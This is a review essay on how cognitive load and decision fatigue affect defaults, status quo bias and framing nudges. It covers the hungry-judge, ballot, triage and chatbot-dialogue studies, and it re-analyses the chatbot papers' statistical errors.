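Defaults can also affect cognitive load, because a good default saves people from having to think. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024), in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, tested this by giving people 60 seconds to split between two tasks, switching whenever they wanted. One task paid €0.30 for finding the largest of five sums, with one sum already selected. The other was a memory game with 20 face-down cards that paid €0.03 for each matching pair, or €0.30 for all ten.

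The experimenters then made the sums easier by giving some people simpler ones and others a default that was more likely to be correct. Performance on the sums improved by 21% with simpler sums and by 18% with the better default. Each change also improved performance on the memory game by 22%, although the game itself had not changed. People spent 39% less time on the sums with simpler sums and 26% less with the better default, and they used some of the time they saved to find more pairs.

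Who gained from better defaults, and on which task, depended on how much attention people had to spare. The sums accounted for 89% of the extra earnings among the quarter of participants with the least capacity, but only 3% among the quarter with the most. The high-capacity group had been getting most of the sums right anyway, and the default let them stop working on the sums and turn to the cards. Measuring only the sums would have missed nearly all of this group's gain.

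Simplifying the sums cut the share of rounds in which people ignored them completely from an initial 16% to 8%. Better defaults did not have this effect, and they led most people to pay less attention to the sums. This could be a disadvantage if the default later becomes outdated, because fewer people would be checking the sums.

Conversely, drawing people's attention to a choice can make them do worse at their other task. In an online experiment in the earlier study, which Bachler and colleagues reproduced, such an intervention reduced the share of card pairs that people found from about 73% to 62%. A screen that forces the traveller to answer yes or no to insurance may make her think about insurance, but it leaves her less attention for checking that she has booked the right date.

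This two-way relation also complicates the design of load experiments. If keeping the default frees attention, people who have one can give more attention to remembering the digits. In Altmann and colleagues' 2019 experiment, people with seven digits recalled them correctly in 77.9% of rounds when they could ignore the sums and keep the default, and in 74.4% when they had to pick a sum themselves. A researcher who excluded people who failed the recall test would exclude slightly more from the group without a default, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

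In the 2024 experiment, the instructions told people how good the default was, and the gains from better defaults depended on their knowing this. Someone who knows that the preselected answer is usually right can rely on it and save her attention for something else. The traveller doesn't know how often the airline's pre-ticked insurance suits people like her, and finding out would take the attention that the default was supposed to save. If she relies on it anyway, she saves the same effort whether the default is good or bad.

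## Tiring work before the choice: depletion and decision fatigue

People in the memory experiments were still holding dots or digits in mind when they chose. The traveller with the cancelled flight no longer has anything to remember when she reaches the insurance box, but forty minutes of rebooking may have tired her.

Two ideas connect tiredness with defaults. Ego depletion is the theory that self-control and deliberate choice use up a limited mental resource, which people restore by resting, eating or cheering up. Decision fatigue is the narrower idea that making many decisions changes the later ones. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, describe it as "a gradual shift toward decisions that are less cognitively effortful".

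In both cases, the status quo matters because it is supposed to be the easy option. Levav (2016), in *Prisoners of Their Own Resources*, argues that forming preferences depletes a mental resource and that people then simplify their decisions by accepting the status quo. His examples are judges who refuse parole and customers who accept a manufacturer's suggested options.

### What a tired person might do

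Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, work out what the theory predicts for a series of decisions. People should keep the status quo more often as they make more decisions, and less often after a break. Because changing something takes more justification than leaving it alone, a person who has just made several changes should also be more depleted than one who has just turned several down.

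Tiredness can also affect choices without a resource running out. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) use an economic model in which tiredness makes thinking take more effort, so people gather less information and rely more on their existing beliefs. That doesn't always favour the default, because a tired traveller who already thinks insurance is a waste of money may untick the preselected box without reading the terms.

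### Ego depletion in many laboratories

In a typical depletion experiment, one group does a demanding task and the other an easy one, and researchers then compare how the groups do on a second task, often a test of self-control. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, cites a meta-analysis that corrected the published results for publication bias and put the effect between d = −0.10 and 0.25.

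Large replications have since found effects near the middle of that range. One with 23 laboratories and 2,142 participants found d = 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero, though critics disputed what this result meant. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues, who included long-standing proponents of the theory, also found no significant effect (d = 0.06) across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The same year, Dang and colleagues found a small but significant effect (d = 0.10) across 12 laboratories.

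If the largest of these estimates applied to defaults, it would raise the share of people who keep one from 50% to about 54%. Detecting it with 80% power would take nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,570

These experiments measured self-control, so they don't directly show how tired people respond to a pre-ticked box. They also used short tasks, and a whole working day may be more tiring. But they make it hard to assume that ego depletion is the cause whenever people's choices change over time.

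### Configuring a car

The best evidence that earlier decisions affect whether people take defaults comes from *Order in Product Customization Decisions*. Levav, Heitmann and colleagues ran three field experiments in which customers customized a suit or a car. The firm suggested a default for each feature. The experimenters varied only the order of the features, so some customers started with the features that had the most options and others with those that had the fewest.

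A conference paper with the same title, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), predicts that customers will treat each decision almost as if it were the last, without saving effort for later ones. Those who start with the long lists should therefore tire and accept defaults later, even for features with only a few options. Those who start with the short lists should show little sign of tiredness, even when they reach the long lists.

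The order changed how often people accepted the default, which in turn changed the design of the suits and the design and price of the cars. In a 2011 *New York Times Magazine* article, John Tierney put the average price difference in the car study at more than €1,500 per car.

Because the experimenters set the order, differences between the customers are unlikely to explain the result. But the order can affect more than tiredness. Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin found in *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012) that the order in which people shop for several products also influences how they search for each one. Someone who starts with a feature that has four options can easily compare them all and may keep doing so when she reaches one with fifty, while someone who starts with fifty may learn to skim. The two would then keep different numbers of defaults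 even if they were equally tired.

An online experiment with 596 participants gives some support to this doubt. Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, also found that people chose more defaults when the features with many options came first. But these people said choosing was less difficult, and they were more satisfied with their choices. The researchers think the easy decisions at the end shaped people's overall impression and made them less sceptical of the defaults, and that people didn't notice their own depletion. That could be right, but people who weren't depleted at all would probably have given the same answers.

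### Parole before and after lunch

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Most cases were requests for parole, and the rest were requests to change the terms of parole or of a sentence. The judges heard about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions.

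The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues treated refusal as the status quo because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. They suggested that judges fall back on it as they become depleted, but noted that they did not directly measure the judges' mental resources.

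The drop to zero is partly a result of how they drew the graph. Sessions varied in length, so the last points come from only a few cases. When they plotted the first 80% of cases in each session instead of 95%, the rate fell by about 45 points instead of 65, which is still very large. By Glöckner's calculation, a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, roughly 20 to 50 times the effects in the multi-laboratory replications. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that an effect this large can't be psychological and that psychologists should stop citing the study.

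The order of the cases may also not have been random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account but, as Glöckner points out, they didn't say whether it was as large.

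Scheduling could produce the same pattern even if the order of cases were random. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge may avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break. Because long cases more often end in parole, this would move favourable rulings from the end of one session to the start of the next. Glöckner simulated a judge who rules without bias but plans her breaks in this way, and got a decline in favourable rulings similar in shape and size to the real one.

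This explanation requires judges, or the staff around them, to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. In Glöckner's simulations without this foresight, the decline disappeared. It came back when he dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original graph did, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before it. His simulations show that scheduling could explain much of the pattern, though they can't show that it did.

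Daljord and colleagues accepted for the sake of argument that the order was random, and tested the depletion theory on the original data. If granting parole is the more tiring decision, a judge who has granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next. They found the opposite. In their main model, each additional case in a session lowers the log odds of parole by 0.42, and each parole already granted in that session raises them by 0.36:

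change in log odds = −0.42 × cases so far + 0.36 × paroles granted so far

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of granting the first request of a session. Her chance of granting the next one is about 16% after five refusals and about 53% after five grants. According to the depletion theory, she should be more exhausted after the five grants.

This could still be misleading if some judges tire much faster than others. A judge who tires slowly will have granted more requests by any point in the session and will also be more likely to grant the next one, so earlier grants can appear to cause later ones. Daljord and colleagues therefore fitted a separate pattern for each judge. The estimated influence of earlier grants fell by about half on average, from 0.36 to 0.17, and the estimates became much less precise. Only one of the eight judges arguably matched all the theory's predictions, and two clearly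 contradicted the theory.

That is good evidence against this version of depletion, but judges may still have become more likely to refuse for some other reason, such as hunger or plain tiredness. Andersson and colleagues mention an unpublished study that tested the same idea and found a weaker effect. The original result is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much tired people favour the status quo. People nonetheless often cite it to argue for using AI in courts. Chatziathanasiou (2022) criticizes this argument in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* because the effect is doubtful.

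### Further down the ballot

Augenblick and Nicholson's 2016 study of American voters has a stronger design. Areas with more local races have longer ballots, so the same contest can appear early on some ballots and late on others. When a contest came later, more people left it blank or used a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. They estimated that without this fatigue, 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

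The parole study's problem with scheduling doesn't arise here, because nobody moves a proposition down the ballot when it looks difficult. But the voters who skip a question may differ from those who answer it. Suppose 55 of 100 voters would vote yes and 45 would vote no. If the question comes late on the ballot, and 15 yes voters and 3 no voters leave it blank, the no side wins by 42 to 40, although nobody has switched from yes to the status quo. The traveller can't leave the insurance question blank, because if she does nothing, she buys the policy.

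A voter who hasn't studied the last measure on a long ballot may also reasonably vote no to keep the law she knows. This fits the idea that people with less energy to gather information rely on what they already believe.

### Doctors and nurses late in the shift

Most recent work on decision fatigue is about health care. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, of which 13 are about health care, five about financial analysis and two about courts. The studies range from interviews with 14 nurses to an analysis of more than 600,000 earnings forecasts, which found that analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. The review has no category for consumer choice.

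Researchers have found that doctors order fewer cancer screenings later in the day and prescribe more antibiotics and opioids. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* attributes the rise in antibiotics to prescribing being the easier choice, since it satisfies the patient and keeps the appointment short. But in cancer screening, the supposedly easy choice is to do nothing. The same theory can therefore explain both more treatment and less, depending on which option a researcher considers easier. If researchers only decide this after seeing the results, they can attribute almost any trend over the day to fatigue.

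Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by fixing their predictions and analysis in advance. They studied a Swedish telephone service whose nurses advise callers and rate how urgently each caller needs care. The full dataset covers 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses. Callers reach whichever nurse is available, so nobody can save difficult calls for the morning.

The best comparison comes from early to mid-afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for about 40 minutes and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients.

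The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their "personal default", the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. The odds were 1.07 times as high for tired nurses (95% interval 0.94 to 1.20), which raises the share of default ratings from about 48% to 50%. The data fit anything from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5. Nurses were also slightly less likely to give their usual rating just before a break than just after one, the opposite of the prediction. Tired nurses didn't rate calls as noticeably more urgent either (d = 0.05).

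| | Personal default (odds ratio, 95% interval) | Urgency (d, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift compared with start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.00 to 0.10) |
| Before a break compared with after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Andersson and colleagues conclude that in each of the four tests the data are more than 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has the predicted one. This overstates the evidence. The ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers assume is possible, and they allowed for such implausibly large ones that an odds ratio of 1,000 would have been unremarkable. Small effects then count against the fatigue hypothesis even when they are in the predicted direction. If the researchers had instead assumed effects around the odds ratio of 1.5 that they had called relevant, the comparison of shifts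 would favour no effect on personal defaults by only about 2 to 1.

The intervals are a better guide. They rule out effects of the size the researchers were looking for, but not small ones. The tests used far fewer calls than the headline number, with 6,158 for personal defaults in the overlap between shifts and 2,779 around breaks.

A study of the full data could easily have reached the other conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight probably have more urgent problems, and other clinics are closed, so this pattern could appear without fatigue.

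The nurses also had to choose their "personal default" like any other rating, whereas a default in the usual sense is preselected. The result is therefore some evidence about whether tired people fall back on habits, but much weaker evidence about whether they keep a preselected option. The nurses also had a computer system that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have protected their judgments from fatigue.

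### The default never changes

In the car, parole and ballot studies, the researchers did not change which option was the default or status quo, so the studies can show that people chose it more often later on, but not that people became more susceptible to it. In the parole study, refusing was also quicker, took about half as many words to write up (47 compared with 90), and carried less risk of a released prisoner committing another crime. Judges might have refused more often later in the day for any of these reasons, even if refusal had not been the status quo.

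The car study is less open to this objection because a car has many features, each with its own default. For the objection to hold, tired customers would have to start preferring the preselected option for one feature after another. They might do so if firms preselect popular or inexpensive options, since a customer who has lost interest in her car's details may want the standard version.

A better test would vary both the defaults and the order of the features, and compare the default effect between the two orders. This is feasible with real customers, because *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* describes a field study that randomly gave visitors to a car manufacturer's website one of four sets of default settings. The study examined how the effects of defaults develop over a sequence of choices, not how tired people were.

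For now, the experiments with cars and suits give some reason to expect that the traveller would accept more preselected options after a series of complicated choices, whether from tiredness or from a habit of skimming. They can't show how much of this depends on the options being preselected. A difficult conversation with a chatbot before a choice is also tiring, and experimenters can vary both the conversation and the status quo.

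## Choices made after a demanding conversation with a chatbot

Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin have come closest to recreating the traveller's situation. Their participants had either an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot, then made an unrelated choice in the same chat. Pilli and Nallur (2025) described a first version with 756 people in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*. Two papers followed in early 2026. The January paper covers 1,648 people, with 1,100 in experiments on the status quo and 548 in experiments on framing. The February paper analyses the same 1,100 people, so its status quo results do not independently confirm January's.

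### An easy conversation and a hard one

A language model, GPT-4o mini, ran the chatbot from a script and was instructed not to change the questions. Each person talked about one of six subjects: homes, music, films, calendars, banks or messaging apps. The simple dialogue consisted of the six easy yes/no questions mentioned earlier, one of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" as an attention check.

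The complex dialogue followed the same pattern as the one about four musicians whatever the subject, with later items described in terms of earlier ones. In the version about homes, the first home had three bedrooms and the second had twice as many. People had to remember the fourth home, which works out to have six bedrooms, 1,000 square feet and three stars.

In the script Pilli and Nallur published in February, the complex group also answered the six yes/no questions before the four homes. This made the complex group's conversation longer as well as harder, so any effect on their choices could also come from boredom.

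People could also get through much of the complex dialogue without doing the arithmetic. Someone who wants space can prefer the second home because it has twice the bedrooms, without working out that it has six. Only the instruction to remember the fourth home required people to work out the numbers. The whole study, including questionnaires, took about ten minutes on average in the 2025 version, so even the complex dialogue was much shorter than forty minutes of rebooking.

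### How much load the conversation imposed

People in the status quo experiments rated the complex dialogue as much more mentally demanding than the simple one (d = 1.08). In the framing experiments, Pilli and Nallur found a somewhat smaller difference in mental demand (d = 0.85), a difference in effort (d = 0.60), and no detectable difference in physical demand. The six subjects made hardly any difference to the ratings.

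Even with an effect of d = 1.08, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about one in seven people in the complex group found their conversation less demanding than the average person in the simple group did. Because the experiments compare whole groups, these people dilute any effect of load.

People also took longer to reply in the complex dialogue (d = 0.59 in the status quo experiments). The 2025 version gives average response times of 76 seconds after the complex dialogue and 54 after the simple one, which the researchers interpret as people needing more time to decide. When asked afterwards about details of the choice they had faced, the complex group got 85.8% right and the simple group 87.5%, a negligible difference.

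In Altmann and colleagues' experiment, people remembering seven digits often kept the default because they never looked at the sums. In the chatbot study, people seem to have read the choice about as carefully after the hard conversation as after the easy one. If load strengthens status quo bias mainly by stopping people from looking, the hard conversation should have little effect on it.

### A budget, a stock and a job

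Pilli and Nallur took three scenarios from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 questionnaire and cut each to two options. In the first, a safety commission divides its money between safer cars and safer highways, either 60/40 or 50/50. In the second, a person who has inherited money chooses between a moderate-risk stock with an expected return of 9% and a high-risk stock with an expected return of 28% but a 30% chance of losing 40% of its value. In the third, a person chooses between two college jobs, one at a very prestigious East Coast school with a fair chance of tenure and the other at a low-prestige West Coast school with a good chance of tenure.

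Each scenario came in neutral and status quo versions, as in 1988. Participants typed their answer either way, so staying took as much effort as switching. The experiment therefore tested status quo bias and not the effect of pre-ticked boxes, which people can accept by doing nothing.

The following shares use corrected counts, for reasons explained below.

| Option | Dialogue | Share as status quo | Share as alternative | Status quo effect |
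|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | Simple | 49% (25 of 51) | 14% (10 of 73) | 35 points |
| 60/40 budget | Complex | 53% (31 of 59) | 16% (10 of 64) | 37 points |
| Moderate-risk stock | Simple | 74% (43 of 58) | 78% (42 of 54) | −4 points |
| Moderate-risk stock | Complex | 80% (41 of 51) | 79% (44 of 56) | 2 points |
| East Coast job | Simple | 70% (49 of 70) | 47% (24 of 51) | 23 points |
| East Coast job | Complex | 71% (50 of 70) | 43% (21 of 49) | 29 points |

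The status quo had a large effect on the budget choice, a medium effect on the job choice and none on the stock choice, where most people preferred moderate risk regardless of what they had inherited. In the February paper, Cohen's h after the simple and complex dialogues was 0.79 and 0.81 for the budget, 0.09 and 0.04 for the stock, and 0.47 and 0.59 for the job. Pilli and Nallur had predicted that load would interact with status quo bias, but concluded that it did not.

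The complex dialogue didn't change people's general preferences, either. In the neutral versions, 23% chose the 60/40 budget after the simple dialogue and 20% after the complex one. For the moderate stock the shares were 73% and 74%, and for the East Coast job 55% and 58%.

### Counts that don't match the results

The February paper's main tables contain an error. They show that, after the simple dialogue, 42 of 54 people kept the high-risk stock when it was the status quo. If so, the share choosing the moderate stock would have fallen from 74% when it was the status quo to 22% when it was the alternative. That status quo effect, about 52 points or 1.1 on Cohen's h, would be the largest in the experiment, but the same row gives an h of 0.09 and a p-value of 0.657.

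In the appendix, Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could predict each person's choice. One model predicted the moderate stock for everybody in this group and was right 78% of the time, so 42 people chose the moderate stock and 12 kept the risky one. The main tables have these two numbers swapped. They contain the same swap for one group in each of the other scenarios, after both dialogues. The swap hardly matters for the budget, where the two numbers are nearly equal, and matters only moderately for the job.

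The effect sizes match the corrected counts except for the stock after the simple dialogue, where the paper prints 0.09 instead of −0.09. The value should be negative because slightly fewer people chose the moderate stock when they already had it. Omitting the minus sign understates the change between the two dialogues.

### What the status quo results rule out

The corrected counts allow a direct calculation of the interaction, which Pilli and Nallur's separate analyses for each dialogue don't provide. The status quo effect grew after the complex dialogue by 2 points for the budget, 5 for the stock and 6 for the job. Each estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of more than 20 points on either side. Averaging the three gives

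average status quo effect, simple dialogue ≈ 18 points

average status quo effect, complex dialogue ≈ 22 points

interaction ≈ 4 points (95% interval −9 to +17)

The best guess is that the harder conversation made people slightly more attached to the status quo, but the data also fit an effect that shrank by half or nearly doubled. An equivalence test with bounds of 10 points would be inconclusive, since the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +15. On Cohen's h, the average change is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.39. The printed values would give only 0.03, because of the missing minus sign.

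The null result is therefore weaker than the one in the amenities experiment, which ruled out a change of more than about an eighth of the default effect. It is still evidence against a very large effect, because if the complex dialogue had doubled status quo bias in all three scenarios, the average would have risen by 18 points, just outside the interval.

The odds ratios suggest a larger effect of load on the job choice than the percentages do, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for age, sex, country and a few other things, Pilli and Nallur found that having the East Coast job multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.35 after the simple dialogue and by 5.20 after the complex one. The two intervals overlap heavily (1.03 to 5.31 and 1.98 to 13.64), and the difference between the odds ratios has a p-value of about 0.2. For the budget, the odds ratio fell instead, from about 8 to about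 5.

The groups in the stock scenario also differed in ways that random assignment should have prevented. After the simple dialogue, 45 of the 58 people who had inherited the moderate stock were women, compared with 10 of the 54 who had inherited the risky one. About half of the moderate-stock group lived in the United States, compared with about an eighth of the risky-stock group. Random assignment would produce such a large difference in the share of women less than once in a million times, so perhaps the researchers recruited the groups at different times or from different pools.

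The imbalance was smaller after the complex dialogue (71% women against 43%), so it could slightly distort the interaction. If women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose moderate risk, the imbalance would add about 6 points to the apparent status quo effect after the simple dialogue and about 3 after the complex one, making the interaction look about 3 points too small. This distortion is small compared with the uncertainty from the sample size, and the adjusted analysis included sex and country. But the imbalance is still a reason not to put much weight on the stock results.

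Pilli and Nallur offer two explanations for the null result and call them speculative. One is that status quo bias comes more from emotional attachment than from saving effort, so cognitive load doesn't increase it. The other is that choosing between two options, such as College A and College B, was too simple for load to matter. Earlier work suggests that people stick with the status quo when they have too many options. The second explanation is easy to test, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire also had versions with three and four options.

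### The first version and its trend

In their 2025 paper, Pilli and Nallur interpreted similar data differently. They reported that the complex dialogue "consistently shifted effect-sizes toward our hypothesis" and concluded that cognitive load "can meaningfully reinforce biases under specific conditions".

| Cohen's h | Simple dialogue | Complex dialogue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
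| Stock | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Job | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

All three changes are in the predicted direction, but this would happen one time in eight even if load had no effect. The average change is 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.50. Participants also showed little status quo bias in the job scenario after either dialogue. The researchers suggest that their mostly British participants may not have cared about the difference between the American coasts.

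The strongest claim was about the budget. The printed interval for h ran from −0.13 to 1.58 after the simple dialogue, which includes zero, and from 0.07 to 1.53 after the complex one, which doesn't. The researchers took this difference as some evidence that load had an effect. That is the same mistake as concluding that two effects differ because one p-value is below 0.05 and the other is above it.

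In this case there isn't even a contrast to explain, because the printed intervals are too wide. Cohen's h for two groups, and its standard error, are

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

standard error = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group choosing the option and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 41 and 42 people, the standard error is 0.22, and the interval after the simple dialogue should run from 0.29 to 1.15. After the complex one it should run from 0.36 to 1.24. Both exclude zero comfortably, which fits the p-values of 0.002 and 0.001 that the paper gives for them.

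Many of the same people probably appear in the 2025 and 2026 data. Both versions cite the same preregistration. Each version has 36 counts of people, one for each option in every combination of three scenarios, two dialogues and three versions of the scenario. The 2026 counts are all at least as large as the matching 2025 counts, as they would be if Pilli and Nallur had simply kept recruiting. This isn't proof, because a larger study would usually produce larger counts anyway. However, nobody in 2025 reported using outside tools such as pen and paper, whereas the researchers excluded 63 people for it in 2026. Still, it would be unsafe to count the two versions as independent evidence.

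If the later data include the earlier data, the trend weakened as more people took part. The average change in h fell from 0.14 to 0.09, and the change for the stock fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

### Three framing problems

The January paper finds more support for an effect of load. It adds experiments on framing (describing the same options in different words) and reports that the complex dialogue "selectively, but significantly" increased the effect of biases. Each of the 548 UK participants had one conversation and answered one of three problems in one of two wordings.

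The risky-choice problem is about 100 people trapped in a tunnel after a traffic accident. One plan saves 25 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Half of the participants read the plans in terms of people saved. The other half read them in terms of deaths, with the certain plan described as 75 people dying. Both plans have the same expected result in either wording. People usually prefer the certain plan when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

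In the goal-framing problem, people chose whether to make a ten-mile trip by car or public transport. Some also read that a commuter who gives up the car saves about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, or more than 21,700 kilograms a year. The yearly figure is wrong, since 9 kilograms a day is about 3,300 a year, but the error would only make the nudge stronger for people who didn't check.

In the attribute-framing problem, people choose between a nearer restaurant rated 6 out of 10 and a farther one rated 7. The distances appear either in miles (5 and 9) or in minutes on the bus (12 and 22).

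| Cohen's h | Simple dialogue | Complex dialogue | Change | z reported | z recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.205 | 0.730 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 1.75 |
| Goal | 0.225 | 0.567 | 0.34 | 2.29 | 1.13 |
| Attribute | 0.291 | 0.135 | −0.16 | −1.10 | −0.54 |

A z-value is the change divided by its standard error, and it is significant at the usual threshold if it is above 1.96 or below -1.96. On the reported values, load amplified the framing effect in the first two problems. Pilli and Nallur therefore conclude that a demanding conversation can strengthen framing effects but does not affect status quo bias.

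### Standard errors that are half the right size

The recalculated values in the table use the group sizes in the January paper's appendix, which lists 44 to 53 people in each of the 12 framing groups. For risky choice there were 45, 44, 44 and 44:

standard error of the change = √(1/45 + 1/44 + 1/44 + 1/44) ≈ 0.30

z = (0.730 − 0.205) / 0.30 ≈ 1.75

The paper's z of 3.53 implies a standard error of about 0.15, half as large. Halving the standard error has the same effect as counting each participant four times.

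Other figures from the same researchers confirm that the January intervals are too narrow. For the budget scenario after the simple dialogue, the interval for h is 0.60 to 0.96 in the January paper and 0.43 to 1.15 in the February paper, although both use the same 124 people. The standard formula gives the wider interval. In the January table, the interval and p-value for goal framing after the simple dialogue also cannot both be right, because the interval, 0.019 to 0.432, excludes zero while the p-value is 0.388.

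With the correct standard errors, none of the three changes is significant. The 95% interval for the change in h runs from −0.06 to 1.11 for risky choice (p ≈ 0.08), from −0.25 to 0.93 for the goal problem (p ≈ 0.26), and from −0.72 to 0.41 for the restaurants (p ≈ 0.59). The risky-choice result remains suggestive, but Pilli and Nallur tested six problems for an interaction with load, and one p-value of 0.08 among six would occur fairly often by chance.

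The sample was too small to test whether the framing effect changed between dialogues. The researchers planned for about 42 people per group, which is enough to detect a medium-sized framing effect within one dialogue. With 44 people per group, a change between dialogues would have to be about 0.84 on Cohen's h for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the entire framing effect in any group. Detecting a change the size of the one in the goal problem would take about 270 people per group, six times as many as took part.

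### Where the two larger changes came from

The percentages behind the effect sizes show that the two apparent amplifications are quite different. The January paper gives few of these percentages directly, but it lists how often a language model predicted people's choices correctly. In the goal problem, the model predicted public transport for everybody when it was given only the question, so its success rate equals the share of people who chose public transport. Counts calculated this way reproduce the paper's effect sizes to the third decimal place.

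| Chose public transport | Without the note | With the note | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dialogue | 36% (16 of 44) | 48% (21 of 44) | 11 points |
| Complex dialogue | 14% (6 of 44) | 39% (17 of 44) | 25 points |

After the complex dialogue, fewer people chose public transport, with or without the note. The note's effect grew only because the share fell more among people who didn't see it, from 36% to 14%. This still counts as greater susceptibility, even though people who saw the note didn't choose public transport more often than before. One explanation is that people under cognitive load fall back on habits such as driving, and the note partly offsets this. Another is that the 44 people who saw no note after the simple dialogue happened to include unusually many bus and train users.

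Earlier work suggests that the difference between the two dialogues is at least partly due to chance. The survey experiment from which Pilli and Nallur took the question found an effect of h = 0.675 with no demanding conversation beforehand. That is larger than the effect after the complex dialogue (0.567) and three times the effect after the simple one. If the true effect is close to 0.6 with or without a demanding conversation, the small effect after the simple dialogue is the odd result, and the complex dialogue did not amplify the effect. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, though, because the original survey also offered a third option that combined several kinds of transport.

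The results of the risky-choice problem are what one would expect if load really amplified the framing effect. By the same kind of calculation, 47% of people chose the certain plan after the simple dialogue when they read about lives saved, and 36% when they read about deaths. After the complex dialogue, the shares were 64% and 27%. The share rose with the first wording and fell with the second, so the framing effect grew from 10 points to 36. The earlier study that the problem came from found an effect of h = 0.193 without any load, almost the same as after the simple dialogue.

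This is the best evidence in the three papers that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to anything. But the interval for the change runs from about −2 to +54 points, which is compatible with almost no change or an implausibly large one. The estimate is also probably too high because the sample is so small.

### Framing compared with the status quo

Pilli and Nallur's main conclusion is that load affects framing but not status quo bias. Supporting it would require evidence that load changes the framing effect reliably more than the status quo effect. The average change in h is 0.24 for the three framing problems and 0.09 for the three status quo scenarios. The difference is 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.60, so the data don't show that the two biases respond differently to load.

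Across all six problems, the complex dialogue increased the effect by an average of 0.16 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.39), or about 8 percentage points for an option that around half of people choose. This suggests that a demanding conversation may make people somewhat easier to influence, but the estimate depends heavily on the tunnel problem. Without it, the average change is 0.09.

About 3,200 people in the groups being compared would be enough to detect a true change of 0.2 across the six problems. The 2026 experiments had 1,254, not counting those who saw a neutral version.

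## Framing, anchoring, social norms and other nudges under load

A default takes effect when people do nothing, but some other nudges work only if people do something first. A hotel sign about how many guests reuse their towels affects only guests who read it, while a bowl of crisps within arm's reach needs no reading. Load could weaken the sign's effect and strengthen the bowl's, so results for defaults may not apply to either.

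Load can act at two points. People under load may fail to take the nudge in, which weakens it, or fail to resist it, which strengthens it:

share influenced = share who take the nudge in × share of those who don't resist it

Suppose 80% of hotel guests read a sign asking them to reuse towels, and half of those readers comply. The sign influences 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of guests. If load cuts the share who read it to 50% but raises compliance among readers to 80%, the sign still influences 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%. A null result for a written message could therefore reflect two large effects that cancel out. Everyone who sits next to crisps is exposed to that nudge without having to read anything, so in this model load can only strengthen its effect or leave it unchanged.

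### The nudgeability review

De Ridder and colleagues reviewed experiments on people who were under load, short of time or low in self-control. In most of these experiments, a nudge worked about as well on these people as on a comparison group.

Hunter and colleagues (2018 and 2019) studied food placement. People are more likely to take food that is closer to them, and this was equally true of people with more and less cognitive capacity. Other studies, including one on snacks by Missbach and König (2016), used the tendency to pick the middle item in a row, and low self-control did not make that tendency stronger. Brunner (2013) made snacks slightly harder to get by having people use sugar tongs, and cognitive load did not change the effect of the tongs.

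In a later chapter, *Nudgeability and beyond*, de Ridder (2023) suggests thinking of nudges as opportunities for action that people notice on the spot and can still consider rationally. On that view, someone who reaches for a nearby snack isn't failing to resist it, so there is no resistance for load to remove. There is also little reason to expect a memory task to change the physical effort that the tongs add.

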